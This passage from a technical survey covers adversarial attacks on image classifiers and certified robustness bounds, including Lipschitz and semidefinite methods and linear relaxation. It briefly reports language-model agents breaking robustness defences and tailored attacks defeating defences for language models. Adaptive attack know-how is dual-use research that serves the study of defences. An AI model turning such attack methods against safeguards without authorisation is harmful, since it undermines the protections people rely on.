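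They used different remedies for different causes of masking. Some defences contain a step that has no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces a brightness of 0.66 with the digits 1111110000. The attack replaces such a step with a smooth approximation, but only when it computes the gradient, a remedy similar to the one Weng and colleagues used for CLEVER. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80% under attack, which the new attack reduced to 30%. Adversarial training alone achieved 47% at the same radius, so the encoding had made the network weaker.

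Other defences add randomness, which makes any single gradient unreliable. One resized and padded each image at random. Its designers thought it "computationally impossible" to attack all the random choices together, and their own strongest attack left accuracy at 32.8%. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws, and accuracy fell to zero. When very long computations made gradients vanish or explode, they replaced the part responsible with an approximation or rewrote the problem in other variables.

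The two defences that did not mask gradients were both forms of adversarial training, and the attacks did not disprove their claims.

Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of masking:

- A single-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- An attack that does not use gradients does better than one that does.
- An attack with an unlimited radius fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds failures that the gradient attack misses.
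- A larger radius does not make the attack more successful.

The stuck attack on the worked network shows the third sign, because it fails even with an unlimited radius. But a defence can mask gradients without showing any of the signs. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) criticised later researchers for treating the list as a conclusive test.

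An *adaptive attack* is designed for a particular defence, using knowledge of how that defence works. Almost no defence papers included such an attack in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) studied thirteen defences from leading conferences and broke all of them using only well-known techniques. Many of the original evaluations had reused an attack that had worked on an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one.

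One of the thirteen defences, *k-winners-take-all*, keeps the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. This makes the score jump after tiny changes to the input, so the gradient at one point gives little information about the surrounding region. Tramèr and colleagues averaged gradients over 20,000 random points around the input and used the average to direct their attack. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from a reported 50.0% to 0.16%. AutoAttack, which was not designed for this defence, had reduced the accuracy of a network of the same type to 18.50%.

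Another defence tried to detect altered images by adding noise and watching how the scores changed. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. The standard attacks were easy to detect because they produced either unusually confident predictions or inputs very close to a decision boundary. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each image until its scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class and stayed stable under noise. The detector caught none of these images. Because no single strategy worked against all thirteen defences, the researchers concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

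### Automated evaluation in 2025 and 2026

That conclusion now needs qualifying. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language-model agents could do this work. An agent receives a defence's description and code and must produce altered images that defeat the defence. The researchers searched 612,495 papers for defences, got 51 implementations to run, and added 24 simplified ones from a course on evaluating robustness.

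In the final version of *AutoAdvExBench*, the strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the course exercises and 37% of the real defences. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the later Opus 4 broke similar shares of the exercises (75% and 79%), but Sonnet broke 13% of the real defences and Opus broke 30%. Agents built on newer models may well do better. Published attacks had already broken some of the defences, and the models could have seen those attacks in training. In early tests, however, giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not significantly improve its results.

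The testing program *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) combines more than 50 attacks with a preliminary check for masked gradients. In Talluri's tests, 92% of the cases that the check flagged did involve masking, but this figure does not show how many masked networks the check missed. Talluri also found a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness when the tests covered several norms and kinds of perturbation. A network that withstands one kind of perturbation may therefore be weak against another.

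Older problems also keep returning. Talluri summarises 2025 work on defences that use an image generator to clean each input before classification. Their apparent robustness collapsed once attackers computed the gradients correctly and took enough random samples. Another 2025 study found that TRADES, an established variant of adversarial training, can mask gradients under some training settings. Also in 2025, tailored attacks defeated most of twelve published defences for language models.

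### The canary audit

Attacked accuracy is an average over ordinary test inputs, so it can hide weak spots. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) look for them by planting mislabelled examples, which they call *canaries*, in the training data.

The researchers first train a reference network and use it to find images whose correct class could easily lose its lead over the runner-up. They estimate the smallest lead within the ball as the current lead minus R times the 1-norm of its gradient, and choose the images with the lowest estimates. They relabel each chosen image as its runner-up class, leaving the pixels unchanged. They then train a new network on the altered data and check which false labels it has learned. Finally, they use PGD to search for a small change to the input that makes the new network predict the original, correct label.

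The main experiment used the adversarial training method of Mądry and colleagues on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the training images relabelled as canaries. An ordinary attack with a radius of 8/255 succeeded on 36.82% of the test images that the network had classified correctly. Projected gradient descent (PGD) recovered the original label for 91.10% of the canaries, and a radius of 4/255 was enough for 61.13% of them.

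These percentages measure different things. The 91.10% covers only the canaries whose false label the network had learned, which were 67.40% of the total, so PGD recovered about 61% of all the canaries. More importantly, a canary's label contradicts what the network has learned from thousands of similar images, so the network has to fit it as a small exception. A slight change can move the image out of that exception and back to the answer that the rest of the training data supports, whereas an ordinary attack has to push an image away from that answer. The audit therefore does not show that the true success rate on ordinary images is 91% instead of 37%.

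A control experiment suggests that the false labels cause much of the difference. When Jung and Szyller chose both the images and the false labels at random, the network learned only 3% of the labels, but PGD still reversed 80% of those. The 80% figure is imprecise because canaries made up 1% of the 50,000 training images, and 3% of these 500 canaries is only 15. When random images were given the runner-up label instead, the sample was larger, at 67, and PGD reversed about 85%.

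The audit shows that adversarial training can leave a network very unstable around some of its training examples. It also reveals differences that the usual scores don't show. With TRADES, the ordinary attack success rate was 38.65%, close to that of the main experiment, but the recovery rate was only 64.29%. These recovery rates are lower bounds, because the attack used 20 steps from the unaltered canary, without random restarts, and could have missed some successful changes.

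Jung and Szyller also audited two kinds of network that come with certificates. No attack succeeded within a certified radius. The certificates also showed which inputs were weak. For one kind of network, the mean certified radius was 0.449 on ordinary images and 0.061 on canaries.

### The case for proofs

A successful attack proves that a network is unstable at an input, and anyone can confirm this by running the network on the altered input. But a failed attack proves nothing about the inputs it did not try, and the argument for preferring proofs to tests starts from this limitation. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs to find only one attack that works, while a defender must show that none can.

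Testing every input is also impossible. If each of the 150,528 values in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels can move by up to four brightness steps in either direction, the ball contains 9^150,528 images, a number with more than 143,000 digits. Failed attacks alone therefore cannot prove that no input in the ball changes the prediction. A sound upper bound on the network's sensitivity covers all of these images in one calculation.

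A failed attack is evidence of stability when there is good reason to think that the attack works well on the network in question. For example, after years of work on stronger attacks, AutoAttack lowered the attacked accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues only from 47.04% to 44.04%. But the designers of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had thought their own tests were adequate. The strength of the evidence depends on how well the attack searches, which is hard to judge from a failed attack.

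Defenders of testing can reply that proofs are often unavailable. Square Attack works on any classifier that returns scores, even if its weights are secret or its structure is too complicated for anyone to compute a useful bound. Testing also covers the program that actually runs, including its rounding errors and programming mistakes, whereas a proof may describe an idealised network. Researchers have used attacks to refute faulty certificates.

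Tests also help show whether a bound is tight enough to be useful. On the ordinary network that Tsuzuku and colleagues studied, the median change made by the attack was about 80 times the median certified radius, so the bound, the attack or both were far from the true radius. By contrast, Croce and Hein report a digit network with a proven accuracy of 93.32% and an attacked accuracy of 93.96%, so neither the proof nor the attack could be improved much. Tests are therefore worth running alongside proofs, although a failed attack does not prove that a network is stable.

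Tests can contribute to a guarantee if a bound covers the inputs between them. Suppose the Lipschitz constant of the worked network is known only to be at most 2. The score of −1 at x = 0 then certifies a radius of 0.5. Running the network at −0.5 and 0.5 gives a score of −0.5 both times, which certifies a radius of 0.25 around each of those points. Together, the three runs prove that the answer is "no" for every input less than 0.75 from zero. With one input variable, this takes only two extra runs, but the number needed to cover a ball this way generally grows exponentially with the number of variables. For images, the guarantee therefore has to come almost entirely from the bound.

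## Guaranteed bounds on the sensitivity of a whole network

A proven upper bound on a network's global Lipschitz constant holds for every input, so it only has to be calculated once. Certifying an image then takes one run of the network and one division. The hard part is finding a bound close to the true constant.

### The product bound

When the output of one function becomes the input of another, the Lipschitz constant of the combination is at most the product of the two constants, as Luo and colleagues prove in their review. If one function stretches a change by at most 3 and the next by at most 2, together they stretch it by at most 6. Each matrix layer contributes its spectral norm and ReLU contributes a factor of 1, so a network with weight matrices W₁ to W_m satisfies

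L ≤ ‖W_m‖ · … · ‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁‖.

This is the *product bound*, which *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) calls the "trivial bound". In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues computed its factors for AlexNet as 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected layers. These factors are small, but their product is about 793,000, and it leaves out AlexNet's contrast-normalisation layers. With a margin of 10, this bound would certify a radius of only 0.000009. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, obtained 36.2 million for a version of AlexNet with different weights.

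The product of the layers' norms is usually far too large because it is exact only when every layer amplifies the same change as much as it can. In practice, consecutive layers rarely amplify the same direction most. Suppose one layer multiplies x₁ by 2 and x₂ by ½, and the next does the reverse. Each has a norm of 2, so the product bound is 4. But the two layers cancel each other, and ReLU can only shrink a change, so the true constant is 1. With five such pairs in a row, the product bound grows to 1,024 while the true constant stays at 1.

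ReLU can bring the directions closer together by switching some units off, but only to a limited extent. Scaman and Virmaux analyse wide layers that each have one dominant direction, chosen at random. For these, the product bound is too large by a factor of at least about π per activation layer. With five matrix layers, and so four activation layers, the bound is almost 100 times too large.

They also trained networks with only two inputs, for which a grid search comes close to the true constant. With four layers, the product bound was 33 and the grid search found 6.6. With ten layers, the figures were 19,248 and 17.1.

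More accurate constants for the activation functions can lower the product. Scaman and Virmaux used 1 for the sigmoid, but Luo and colleagues show that the correct value is ¼. In a network with three sigmoid layers, this correction makes the bound 64 times smaller. It doesn't lower the bound for ReLU layers, because ReLU's constant is 1.

In the worked network, W₁ is the column (1, −1) and W₂ is the row (1, 1). Each has a spectral norm of √2, so the product bound is 2. The score at x = 0 is −1, so the certified radius there is 0.5, half the true radius.

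### Computing the norm of a layer

The usual way to compute a spectral norm is *power iteration*. It starts with a random vector v of length 1, multiplies it by W and then by the transpose Wᵀ, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. The vector gradually turns towards the direction that W stretches most, and the length of Wv approaches the spectral norm. W cannot stretch a vector of length 1 by more than the spectral norm, so every estimate is at or below the true value.

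A sound certificate needs a value at or above it, which *Gram iteration* provides. This method relies on two facts: the Frobenius norm of a matrix is never smaller than its spectral norm, and the singular values of WᵀW are the squares of those of W. Set G₀ = W and repeatedly compute G_{k+1} = G_kᵀG_k. Then

‖W‖ ≤ (‖G_k‖_F)^(1/2^k).

The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. Each round of squaring increases the largest singular value's share of this sum, so the bound quickly falls towards the spectral norm. Software has to rescale the matrices as it squares them, because their entries would otherwise soon become too large or too small to store.

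The matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1) has a spectral norm of 2. Starting power iteration from the direction (1, 1), the two methods give:

| Rounds | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.581 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

Stopping Gram iteration early makes the certified radius smaller than necessary, whereas stopping power iteration early underestimates the norm, which makes the radius too large and can produce false certificates. Power iteration converges slowly when the two largest singular values are close together. If it started exactly at (0, 1) in this example, it would return 1 at every iteration.

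Convolutional layers have enormous matrices. For a layer that turns a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels into 64 maps of the same size, the matrix has about 480 billion entries, most of them zero. Scaman and Virmaux avoid writing out the matrix W of a layer f by using automatic differentiation to compute the product WᵀWx, which equals the gradient of ½‖f(x) − f(0)‖² with respect to x. Szegedy and colleagues instead use a Fourier transform to break the convolution into many small matrices, one for each frequency. The largest of their norms is the norm of the layer.

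### The difficulty of the exact constant

Computing a network's Lipschitz constant exactly, instead of bounding it, is hard even for a ReLU network with one hidden layer and one output. At any input, the gradient of such a network is a sum of vectors, one for each hidden unit that is on. Each unit's vector is its row of W₁ multiplied by its output weight. The Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest sum that can occur. But 60 units have about 10¹⁸ possible on/off patterns, and there is no known shortcut that always finds the pattern with the longest sum.

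Scaman and Virmaux prove that computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, even for networks with two matrix layers. They show that any method for solving this problem could also maximize a convex quadratic function over a cube, which was already known to be NP-hard. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can compute the exact constant of every such network in time that grows polynomially with the network's size.

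The theorem concerns computing exact values for the hardest networks. It does not rule out exact calculations on small networks, such as those that Jordan and Dimakis analysed, or fast upper bounds that are not always exact.

Scaman and Virmaux's method, SeqLip, searches for the worst on/off pattern between each pair of neighbouring layers and multiplies the results. On the ten-layer network with two inputs, it reduced the bound from 19,248 to 2,463. It can try every pattern when a layer has up to about 20 units. For larger layers it uses a greedy search, which may miss the worst pattern, so the result is not guaranteed to be an upper bound.

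### Bounds from averaged activations

Combettes and Pesquet (2019), in *Lipschitz Certificates for Layered Network Structures Driven by Averaged Activation Operators*, improve on the product by using more information about the activation functions. They call a function R *α-averaged* if

R(x) = (1 − α)x + αQ(x),

where Q has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 and α is between 0 and 1. ReLU is ½-averaged, because ReLU(x) = ½x + ½|x|. The sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent are also ½-averaged.

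In a network with two matrix layers, this splits the effect of an input change δ into two halves. One half passes through the plain part ½x, so the network multiplies it by the single matrix W₂W₁. The other passes through Q, for which the product bound is the best available limit. Adding the two gives

L ≤ ½‖W₂W₁‖ + ½‖W₂‖·‖W₁‖.

In the worked network, W₂W₁ = 1·1 + 1·(−1) = 0, so the bound is ½·0 + ½·2 = 1. This is the true constant, and the certified radius of 1 is also exact.

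For three matrix layers, the bound is the average of four terms:

¼ (‖W₃W₂W₁‖ + ‖W₃W₂‖·‖W₁‖ + ‖W₃‖·‖W₂W₁‖ + ‖W₃‖·‖W₂‖·‖W₁‖).

The number of terms doubles with each added layer, but Combettes and Pesquet give a recursion that needs only the norm of the product of each run of consecutive matrices. A network with 100 layers has 5,050 such runs.

The gain depends on the activation function. The absolute value function has α = 1, and for a network that uses only such functions the formula reduces to the product bound, which is sometimes exact. If absolute values replaced the two ReLUs in the worked network, the score would be 2|x| − 1, and its constant would be 2, the same as the product bound.

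A tighter bound exists when the activation function acts on each entry separately, as ReLU does. It is the largest norm of W_m D_{m−1} … D₁ W₁, where each D is a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones that turns units off or on. In the worked network, the four on/off patterns give 0, 1, −1 and 0, so the bound is again 1. Combettes and Pesquet compared the two bounds on 1,000 random networks with three matrix layers and 16 hidden units. On average, the averaged formula gave 67% of the product bound, and the search over patterns gave 45%. Each additional hidden unit doubles the number of patterns, so the search takes exponential time.

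When no weight is negative, the bound simplifies to ‖W_m … W₁‖, the norm of the network without its activation functions. For ReLU networks this value is exact, because large positive inputs switch on every unit that depends on the input. ReLU networks with no negative weights are therefore an easy special case of the NP-hard problem of computing the exact Lipschitz constant.

Combettes and Pesquet also extend the pattern-based bound to norms other than the Euclidean one. This can make a large difference for images, because a Euclidean ball must be very large to contain even a small ∞-norm ball.

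### Separate bounds for groups of inputs

A single constant does not show which inputs cause the sensitivity. This matters when the inputs are different kinds of quantity, such as a speed, a distance and a delay. A multivariate version of these bounds gives each input, or group of inputs, its own guaranteed bound. Calculating the bound for a group means holding all the other inputs fixed, which is equivalent to deleting their columns from W₁. Any bound for a whole network then applies to the smaller network.

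A *Lipschitz star* charts the results with one arm for each input. The length of an arm is the bound when only that input changes. Further outlines show the bounds when the other inputs may also change but carry only a fraction ε of the weight. At ε = 1, all inputs have equal weight, so the length of every arm is the global bound.

Suppose a network predicts the duration of a flight in minutes from its distance, departure delay and cruising altitude, each rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1. The designer computes bounds of 12, 4 and 3 on the network's sensitivity to the three inputs. If the inputs change by δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃, changing them one at a time shows that the prediction changes by at most 12|δ₁| + 4|δ₂| + 3|δ₃|. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the global constant is therefore at most √(12² + 4² + 3²) = 13.

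If the recorded delay may be wrong by up to 0.1, the separate bound guarantees that the prediction moves by at most 0.4 minutes, while the global bound guarantees only 1.3 minutes. If the specification allows only 0.2 minutes, the designer can retrain the network with smaller limits on its layers' norms and redraw the star, which would also show whether retraining had made another input more influential. The designer may leave an input such as the airline out of the analysis, because a small change of airline has no meaning.

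### LipSDP

LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, keeps the individual units in the calculation but avoids trying every on/off pattern. It uses the fact that the slopes of ReLU and most other common activation functions are always between 0 and 1.

Take a network with one hidden layer, and let δ be a change in its input. The change in the input of hidden unit i is a_i, the i-th entry of W₁δ. Let b_i be the resulting change in the unit's output. Because of the slope limits, b_i lies between 0 and a_i, and therefore

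b_i(a_i − b_i) ≥ 0.

This quadratic constraint rules out b_i = −a_i when a_i is nonzero. The product bound allows it because it uses only the fact that b_i is no larger than a_i in size. In the worked network, a change δ > 0 gives a₁ = δ and a₂ = −δ. If the second unit could reverse the sign of its change, both outputs would rise by δ and the score would rise by 2δ, which is why the product bound is 2.

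The aim is to prove that ‖W₂b‖² ≤ L²‖δ‖² for every change that the network can produce. LipSDP gives each constraint a multiplier t_i ≥ 0 and looks for values that satisfy

L²‖δ‖² − ‖W₂b‖² − 2 Σ t_i b_i(a_i − b_i) ≥ 0

for all vectors δ and b, including combinations that the network cannot produce. For the combinations that it can produce, the sum is never negative. Moving the sum to the other side then shows that L²‖δ‖² − ‖W₂b‖² is never negative either, so L is a valid upper bound.

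The left side of the inequality is a quadratic expression in δ and b. Let T be the diagonal matrix of the multipliers. Since a = W₁δ, the expression corresponds to the symmetric matrix P with block rows

(L²I, −W₁ᵀT) and (−TW₁, 2T − W₂ᵀW₂),

where I is the identity matrix. The expression is never negative exactly when P is *positive semidefinite*, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalues. L² and the multipliers enter P only linearly, so finding the smallest possible L² is a *semidefinite program*. This is a convex problem, which standard software can solve in polynomial time to any desired accuracy.

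For the worked network, take L = 1 and let T be the identity matrix. The entries of P are then easy to check:

- The top left entry is L² = 1.
- −W₁ᵀT is the row (−1, 1), which completes the first row and, transposed, the first column.
- 2T − W₂ᵀW₂ is the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 2) minus the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), which leaves rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

P therefore has rows (1, −1, 1), (−1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, 1). Its quadratic expression is

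δ² + b₁² + b₂² − 2δb₁ + 2δb₂ − 2b₁b₂ = (δ − b₁ + b₂)²,

which is a square and so can never be negative. This proves that the Lipschitz constant is at most 1. No smaller value could pass a valid test because the true constant is 1, and the certified radius at x = 0 is the exact value of 1. Anyone can repeat this check without solving the program, since a proposed L and T are enough to verify the bound.

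In general, LipSDP gives an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, not its exact value. *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* (2026) notes that the matrix condition is sufficient but not necessary. One reason is that the biases do not appear in P, so the bound has to hold for every choice of biases. For example, the score ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is always 0, so its Lipschitz constant is 0. Changing one bias turns it into ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), which rises with slope 1 between x = 0 and x = 1. The smallest bound that holds for these weights with any biases is 1, and LipSDP gives this bound for both networks.

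For deeper networks, LipSDP combines the constraints of every layer in one large matrix. LipSDP-Neuron has a multiplier for each hidden unit, while LipSDP-Layer has only one for each layer, which makes it faster but its bound looser. Both apply to the Euclidean norm.

### The error in the tightest variant

The original paper also proposed LipSDP-Network, a variant with additional constraints that link pairs of units. Its designers reasoned that all units in a layer share the same activation function, so the slope limits should also apply to the differences between units:

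(b_i − b_j)((a_i − a_j) − (b_i − b_j)) ≥ 0.

This is false. If the inputs of two ReLU units both rise by 1 while one unit is on and the other stays off, then a_i − a_j = 0 but b_i − b_j = 1, and the left side is −1.

This can produce a badly wrong bound, as it does for the score ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1). Both units receive the same change, so a₁ = a₂, and the false constraint forces b₁ = b₂. The variant would then give a Lipschitz constant of 0, although the score rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1. The resulting certificate would wrongly cover every input at any distance.

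Pauli and colleagues published a counterexample in 2021. For this reason, *ECLipsE* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2024) treats only LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer as valid and excludes most settings of a later method, Chordal-LipSDP. The error was in the mathematics, so even a perfectly accurate solver would have returned false bounds.

### Splitting the program by layers

According to Xu and Sivaranjani, LipSDP's running time is proportional to n⁴m⁴ for a network with n hidden layers of m units, so doubling the depth makes it take about 16 times as long. Their method, ECLipsE, uses the fact that each layer interacts only with its neighbours, so the large matrix has non-zero blocks only on the diagonal and directly next to it. A Cholesky decomposition, which eliminates one block after another, turns the test of the whole matrix into an equivalent chain of small tests, one for each layer.

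The loss comes from choosing the multipliers one layer at a time. At each layer, ECLipsE solves a small semidefinite program that takes account of the next layer's weights but not of the layers beyond it. Its cost is proportional to nm⁴, so doubling the depth only doubles the time. A faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, ignores the next layer as well and needs no semidefinite program. For a network with l matrix layers, it works as follows:

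1. Set M₀ to the identity matrix.
2. For each hidden layer i, compute A_i = W_i M_{i−1}⁻¹ W_iᵀ and the multiplier λ_i = 2/‖A_i‖. Then set M_i = λ_i I − ¼λ_i² A_i.
3. At the output layer, return the bound L = √‖W_l M_{l−1}⁻¹ W_lᵀ‖.

In the worked network, A₁ has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1) and a norm of 2, so λ₁ = 1. M₁ then has rows (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75), and its inverse has rows (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5). The last step adds the inverse's four entries, which gives L² = 2. ECLipsE-Fast returns a bound of about 1.41 and a certified radius of 0.71, which is between the product bound's radius of 0.5 and the exact radius of 1. Any multiplier λ below 2 would give L² = 2/λ. ECLipsE uses W₂ to choose λ as close to 2 as possible, which brings the bound down to 1.

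Xu and Sivaranjani tested the methods on random ReLU networks, using a laptop and a time limit of 15 minutes. The table shows their results for networks with 80 units per layer. It gives each bound as a percentage of the product bound, so lower is better.

| Method | Bound, 20 layers | Time, 20 layers | Bound, 100 layers | Time, 100 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipSDP-Neuron | 76.5% | 303 s | no result | over 15 min |
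| ECLipsE | 76.5% | 28 s | 55.7% | 157 s |
| LipSDP-Layer | 87.8% | 125 s | no result | over 15 min |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 88.1% | 0.05 s | 75.1% | 0.14 s |

Splitting the program barely loosened the bounds. ECLipsE matched LipSDP-Neuron to within 0.1 percentage points in about a tenth of the time, and ECLipsE-Fast was more than 2,000 times faster than LipSDP-Layer. Combettes and Pesquet's method gave the lowest values on the smaller networks, but its running time grew rapidly with depth. For layers of 20 units, it took 0.1 seconds with 10 layers and 159 seconds with 20, and it did not finish with 30.

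Another way to speed up LipSDP is to cut the network into pieces, bound each piece and multiply the results. Xu and Sivaranjani did this on a network with 50 layers of 150 units, using LipSDP-Neuron on pieces of five layers. The resulting bound was 75.8% of the product bound and took 451 seconds to compute. ECLipsE gave 74.4% in 388 seconds without cutting the network.

Wide layers remain a problem. ECLipsE failed to finish within 30 minutes on a network with 50 layers of 300 units. ECLipsE-Fast handled 50 layers of 1,000 units in 16 seconds, but its bound was only 9% lower than the product bound obtained by multiplying the norms. On three-layer classifiers of handwritten digits, ECLipsE-Fast and all the semidefinite methods gave similar bounds, and Xu and Sivaranjani recommend ECLipsE-Fast for such shallow networks.

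These percentages measure the improvement over the product bound, so they don't show how close a bound is to the true constant. A bound at 56% of the product bound less than doubles the certified radius. That would not be enough for a network like the ten-layer one that Scaman and Virmaux trained, whose product bound was more than 1,000 times the largest slope that a grid search found. A better method of calculation may therefore not be enough for large networks with ordinary training, which is one reason some designers build layers with a norm of exactly 1.

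ECLipsE can treat a convolutional layer as a very large fully connected layer. Xu and Sivaranjani left for later work methods designed for convolutions and for residual networks, in which some connections skip layers. An extension, *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025), lets each unit have its own slope limits, which allows tighter bounds around a single input.

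## Guaranteed bounds around a single input

A global bound has to cover every possible input, but a certificate only has to cover one perturbation ball. A network often behaves much more simply inside that ball than elsewhere. Methods that use this can certify much larger radii, but they must repeat the calculation for every input.

### Units that cannot switch

Suppose a ReLU unit in the first layer has weights w and receives input z₀ at the centre of the ball. Within radius R, measured in the p-norm, its input stays between z₀ − R‖w‖_q and z₀ + R‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. If both limits are positive, the unit is on throughout the ball and outputs its input unchanged. If both are negative, it is off and outputs zero. If the range includes values on both sides of zero, the unit is *undecided*. When no unit is undecided, the network is linear within the ball, where the Jacobian at the centre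 gives its exact sensitivity.

For inputs within R = 2.5 of x = 3, the input to the worked network's first unit lies between 0.5 and 5.5, and the input to its second lies between −5.5 and −0.5. The first unit is therefore always on and the second always off, so the score is exactly x − 1 throughout this range. Its slope is 1, whereas the global product bound is 2.

Hein and Andriushchenko's local margin formula turns such information into a certificate. Let f_c be the winning score and f_j a rival. Let G_j(R) be the largest q-norm of the gradient of f_c − f_j within B_p(x, R). Then

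certified radius = max over R of min( R, min over j of (f_c(x) − f_j(x)) / G_j(R) ).

When a network outputs a single score, |F(x)| replaces the lead. The worked network's score at x = 3 is 2, so R = 2.5 gives a certified radius of min(2.5, 2/1) = 2. This radius is exact, while the product bound certifies a radius of only 1.

At x = 0, however, both units are undecided at every radius. The methods below differ mainly in how well they limit the effect of such units.

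### Interval propagation

The simplest method computes a lower and an upper limit for every value the network calculates, one layer at a time. If the input intervals of a layer with weight matrix W and bias b have midpoints c and half-widths r, its output intervals have midpoints Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. ReLU then turns each interval [l, u] into [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)]. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

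For the worked network at x = 0 and a radius of 0.8:

1. The input lies in [−0.8, 0.8], and so do the inputs of both units.
2. ReLU turns each of these intervals into [0, 0.8].
3. The sum is at most 1.6, so the score is at most 0.6.

A positive upper limit does not prove the decision, because it leaves "yes" possible as an answer. The true maximum is −0.2. Reaching the limit of 0.6 would require both units to output 0.8 at the same time, but one does so only at x = 0.8 and the other only at x = −0.8. In general, the interval limit for radius R is 2R − 1, so intervals prove the decision only when R is below 0.5.

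This loss of precision occurs in matrix layers, where interval propagation treats related numbers as independent, and it can grow quickly with depth. Suppose a layer replaces (x₁, x₂) with ((x₁ + x₂)/√2, (x₁ − x₂)/√2). Applying this layer twice restores the original values, but each application makes the intervals √2 times as wide. After ten such layers, the intervals are 32 times too wide, even without activation functions.

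Interval bounds are easy to improve by subtracting the last layer's rows of weights before computing the limits, which bounds the difference between two scores directly. For example, if the scores are x and x − 1 with x between −1 and 1, their separate intervals, [−1, 1] and [−2, 0], overlap even though the first score is always exactly 1 higher. Designers can also train a network so that its intervals stay narrow.

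### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation keeps track of how each number depends on the input. Huan Zhang and colleagues introduced the best-known version, CROWN, in 2018. It encloses every undecided ReLU unit, with input limits l < 0 < u, between two straight lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with any α from 0 to 1.

CROWN bounds each ReLU between two lines over the range of inputs the unit can receive. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU curve on that range. To find an upper limit for a score, CROWN works backwards from the output, replacing each ReLU with its upper line if the unit's coefficient is positive and its lower line if the coefficient is negative. At the input, this leaves a linear function a·x + k that is never below the score for any x in the ball. In an ℓ_p ball of radius R around x₀, the largest value of this function is a·x₀ + k + R‖a‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q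 = 1.

In the worked network with a radius of 0.8, l = −0.8 and u = 0.8, so the upper line is 0.5z + 0.4. Substituting it for both units gives

F(x) ≤ (0.5x + 0.4) + (−0.5x + 0.4) − 1 = −0.2.

The terms in x cancel, which cannot happen with interval bounds. Because the upper limit is negative, the answer is "no" throughout the ball. For any radius R, the limit is R − 1, so linear relaxation certifies every radius below 1, the true radius.

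The slope α of the lower line can be any value from 0 to 1. A common rule sets it to 1 if u is larger than −l and to 0 otherwise. This minimises the area between the two lines but may not give the tightest limit for the whole network. If x ranges from −0.5 to 1 in the worked network, the rule gives the first unit a slope of 1 and the second a slope of 0. The lower limit of the score is then x − 1 at x = −0.5, or −1.5. Using a slope of 0 for both gives the exact minimum, −1. A later version, α-CROWN, improves the slopes by gradient ascent. The search can stop early because any slopes from 0 to 1 give a valid limit.

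The method is exact for matrix layers and loses precision only at undecided units. The upper line is furthest above ReLU at z = 0, where the gap is −lu/(u − l). For limits of −0.8 and 0.8 the gap is 0.4, but for −0.01 and 1 it is only about 0.01. These gaps widen the limits in later layers, which leaves more units undecided there. The relaxation therefore becomes looser as the radius of the ball or the depth of the network grows.

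CROWN also takes more computation than interval propagation. It needs limits l and u for every hidden unit and finds them by a separate backward calculation from each layer, so the number of layer-by-layer steps grows with the square of the depth.

### Local Lipschitz constants

The same technique can bound a network's derivatives instead of its scores. Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, add the backward pass, which computes the Jacobian, to the network's chain of calculations and apply linear relaxation to the whole chain. This gives an upper bound on the local Lipschitz constant for input changes measured in the ∞-norm.

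The backward pass adds a new difficulty because it multiplies an uncertain number a by the slope s of an undecided unit, which can be anywhere between 0 and 1. The product sa cannot exceed ReLU(a), so the upper line for ReLU also bounds sa from above. For example, if a lies between −1 and 3, then sa is at most 0.75(a + 1). Shi and colleagues report tighter bounds than other relaxation methods give, and much shorter running times than exact mixed-integer programming, which requires too much computation even for slightly larger networks.

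In the worked network the derivative is s₁ − s₂. Both slopes can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 around x = 0, so the derivative lies between −1 and 1. This gives a local constant of 1 and the exact certified radius of 1.

A Lipschitz certificate treats the steepest slope in the ball as if it could apply all the way from the input to the decision boundary, so it can be weaker than a direct bound on the score. Consider 10·ReLU(x − 0.75) − 1 at x = 0, where the true radius is 0.85. The slope is 0 up to x = 0.75 and 10 beyond, so Hein and Andriushchenko's formula certifies a radius of 0.75. Interval propagation at radius 0.8 gives a score of at most −0.5, which proves that the decision doesn't change within that larger radius.

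For the Euclidean norm, Xu and Sivaranjani's *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* adapts the semidefinite method LipSDP to a ball of radius R. It processes one layer at a time:

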